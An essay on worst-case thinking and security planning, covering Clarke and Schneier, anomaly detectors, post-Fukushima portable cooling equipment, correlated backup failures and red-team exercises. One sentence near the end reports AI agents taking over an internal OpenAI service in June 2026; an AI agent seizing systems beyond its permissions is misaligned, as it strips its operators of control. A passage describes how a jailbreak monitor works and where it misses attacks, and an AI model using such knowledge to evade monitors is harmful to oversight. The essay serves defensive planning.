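The sociologist Lee Clarke wants more worst-case thinking. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) argues that people have come to equate reason with probability and so neglect consequences. In the University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of airline passengers, who know that a crash is very unlikely but also what would happen to them in one. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. His article *Possibilistic thinking* adds that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution of events for calculating probabilities.

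Two of Clarke's examples don't support his argument well. He points out that people sensibly buy life insurance although they will probably survive the day, but insurers can set the price from long records of deaths, so buying it is ordinary reasoning about expected loss. He also blames the poor response to the flooding of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on a failure of imagination. But he says himself that experts had predicted the flood and engineers knew how to prevent it, so officials mainly needed to listen to them.

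Clarke and Schneier disagree less than their titles suggest. Clarke doesn't want anyone to ignore likelihood, and Schneier mainly criticises people who treat a remote possibility as a certainty. Schneier also thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. A red team can often justify a new defence by showing that an attack works, so it has good reason to follow Clarke and try an unlikely attack, then follow Schneier and wait for the result before paying for a defence.

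Some evidence suggests that people can learn to think more widely. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) changed a common planning method to prompt people to consider surprising extremes, and a controlled experiment suggested that the change worked. But people who consider more extremes won't necessarily pick the ones that matter.

### False alarms and findings nobody can check

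A defence that reacts to anything unusual doesn't require anyone to imagine new attacks, but the two detectors of this kind that Zaro tested missed most attacks. They had learned only what harmless traffic looks like, and at the same 1% false-alarm setting they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack traffic. Harmless traffic contains so many oddities that an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to be caught.

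Piet and colleagues had more success by looking at what a jailbreak does. When a model gives a harmful answer, their monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the rest of the prompt still gets the model to produce at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, far more than the detector they retrained every week, but it was better at catching kinds missing from the training data. Its false alarm rate was around 1%, or about 10,000 in a million harmless prompts, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to retrain the detector automatically.

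Red teams also cause false alarms when they report attacks that nobody can carry out yet. Engineers must then either trust the testers or ignore the report. The testers can divide the attack into steps and demonstrate the one that looks least plausible. If they can't test that step, they can state what result would prove them wrong and set a date to review the idea, so that it isn't forgotten or left on the list indefinitely.

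### Portable pumps after Fukushima

Planners can also prepare for an attack, and limit its damage, without predicting the plot. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier considers defences most effective at the beginning and end of an attack, through intelligence, investigation and emergency response. Clarke wants more resources at the local level, because the first people to help in a disaster are usually those nearby.

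The American nuclear industry did this on a large scale after the Fukushima disaster. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high knocked out most of the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Reactors keep producing heat after they shut down, and without power for cooling, three of them melted down. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the American regulator's task force concluded that plants needed explicit requirements for events worse than those they were designed to withstand.

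In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American nuclear plant to be able to keep its reactor and used fuel cool, and protect the containment around the reactor, indefinitely without its installed source of alternating current. Staff start with installed equipment that still works, then switch to portable equipment kept on site, as Nuclear Engineering International describes, and later get outside help. Power Magazine listed diesel pumps, generators, hoses, cables and satellite phones among the purchases, and reported an early suggestion that they might cost up to $2 million per reactor.

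The approach grew out of attack planning after September 11, when nuclear companies prepared for the fires and explosions that a large aircraft could cause. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response* explains that the companies couldn't predict which equipment would be damaged, so they worked out what they would need to keep the fuel cool if the installed systems failed. The same pumps are useful after a plane crash, a flood or an event nobody foresaw.

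Portable equipment can still fail for the same reason as the equipment it replaces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* describes an accident at an Arkansas plant in which a dropped load broke some pipes and water got through openings in the flood barriers. Workers then found dozens of faults in the flood protection that earlier inspections had missed. In a real flood, water could submerge the portable equipment or stop staff from reaching its connections. A plant has to test its emergency plan under bad conditions, just as it tests its main defences.

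The regulator may soon rely more on frequency. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad reform of reactor licensing in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026). The reform would classify events as within or beyond the design basis according to how often the initiating event occurs. This is easier to justify for pump failures, which leave plenty of data, than for a tsunami that comes once in a thousand years.

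### What changes when the threat can adapt

The principle of protecting a function also applies to computer security. For example, offline backups help a hospital regain access to its patients' records whether it lost them to ransomware, a fire or an AI agent. In the comments under *Movie-Plot Threats* (2005), Schneier asks for security that "works even if they didn't know".

Unlike a tsunami, an intruder may well look for the backups. Suppose the main protection fails one time in 100 and the backup one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 1,000. But if the same stolen password opens both, an intruder who uses it to get past the main protection can also get past the backup, so both fail together one time in 100. Backups against an adversary therefore need separate passwords, separate staff or physical separation from the main system.

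A red team can test how well a system would withstand an intruder without knowing how the intruder would get in. The owner gives the testers an administrator's password, and they see how much they could destroy before somebody stops them and whether the staff could restore the system. The results apply whether the break-in uses phishing, a zero-day or a method that doesn't exist yet. Such an exercise might have prepared OpenAI's staff for the agents that took over an internal service in June 2026.

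Recovery can't undo every kind of damage. A hospital can restore deleted records, but it can't take back records that a thief has published, and nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. When a red team looks for attacks without precedent, it should spend most of that time on systems where the first successful attack would do permanent harm, because the owner has to prevent that attack.
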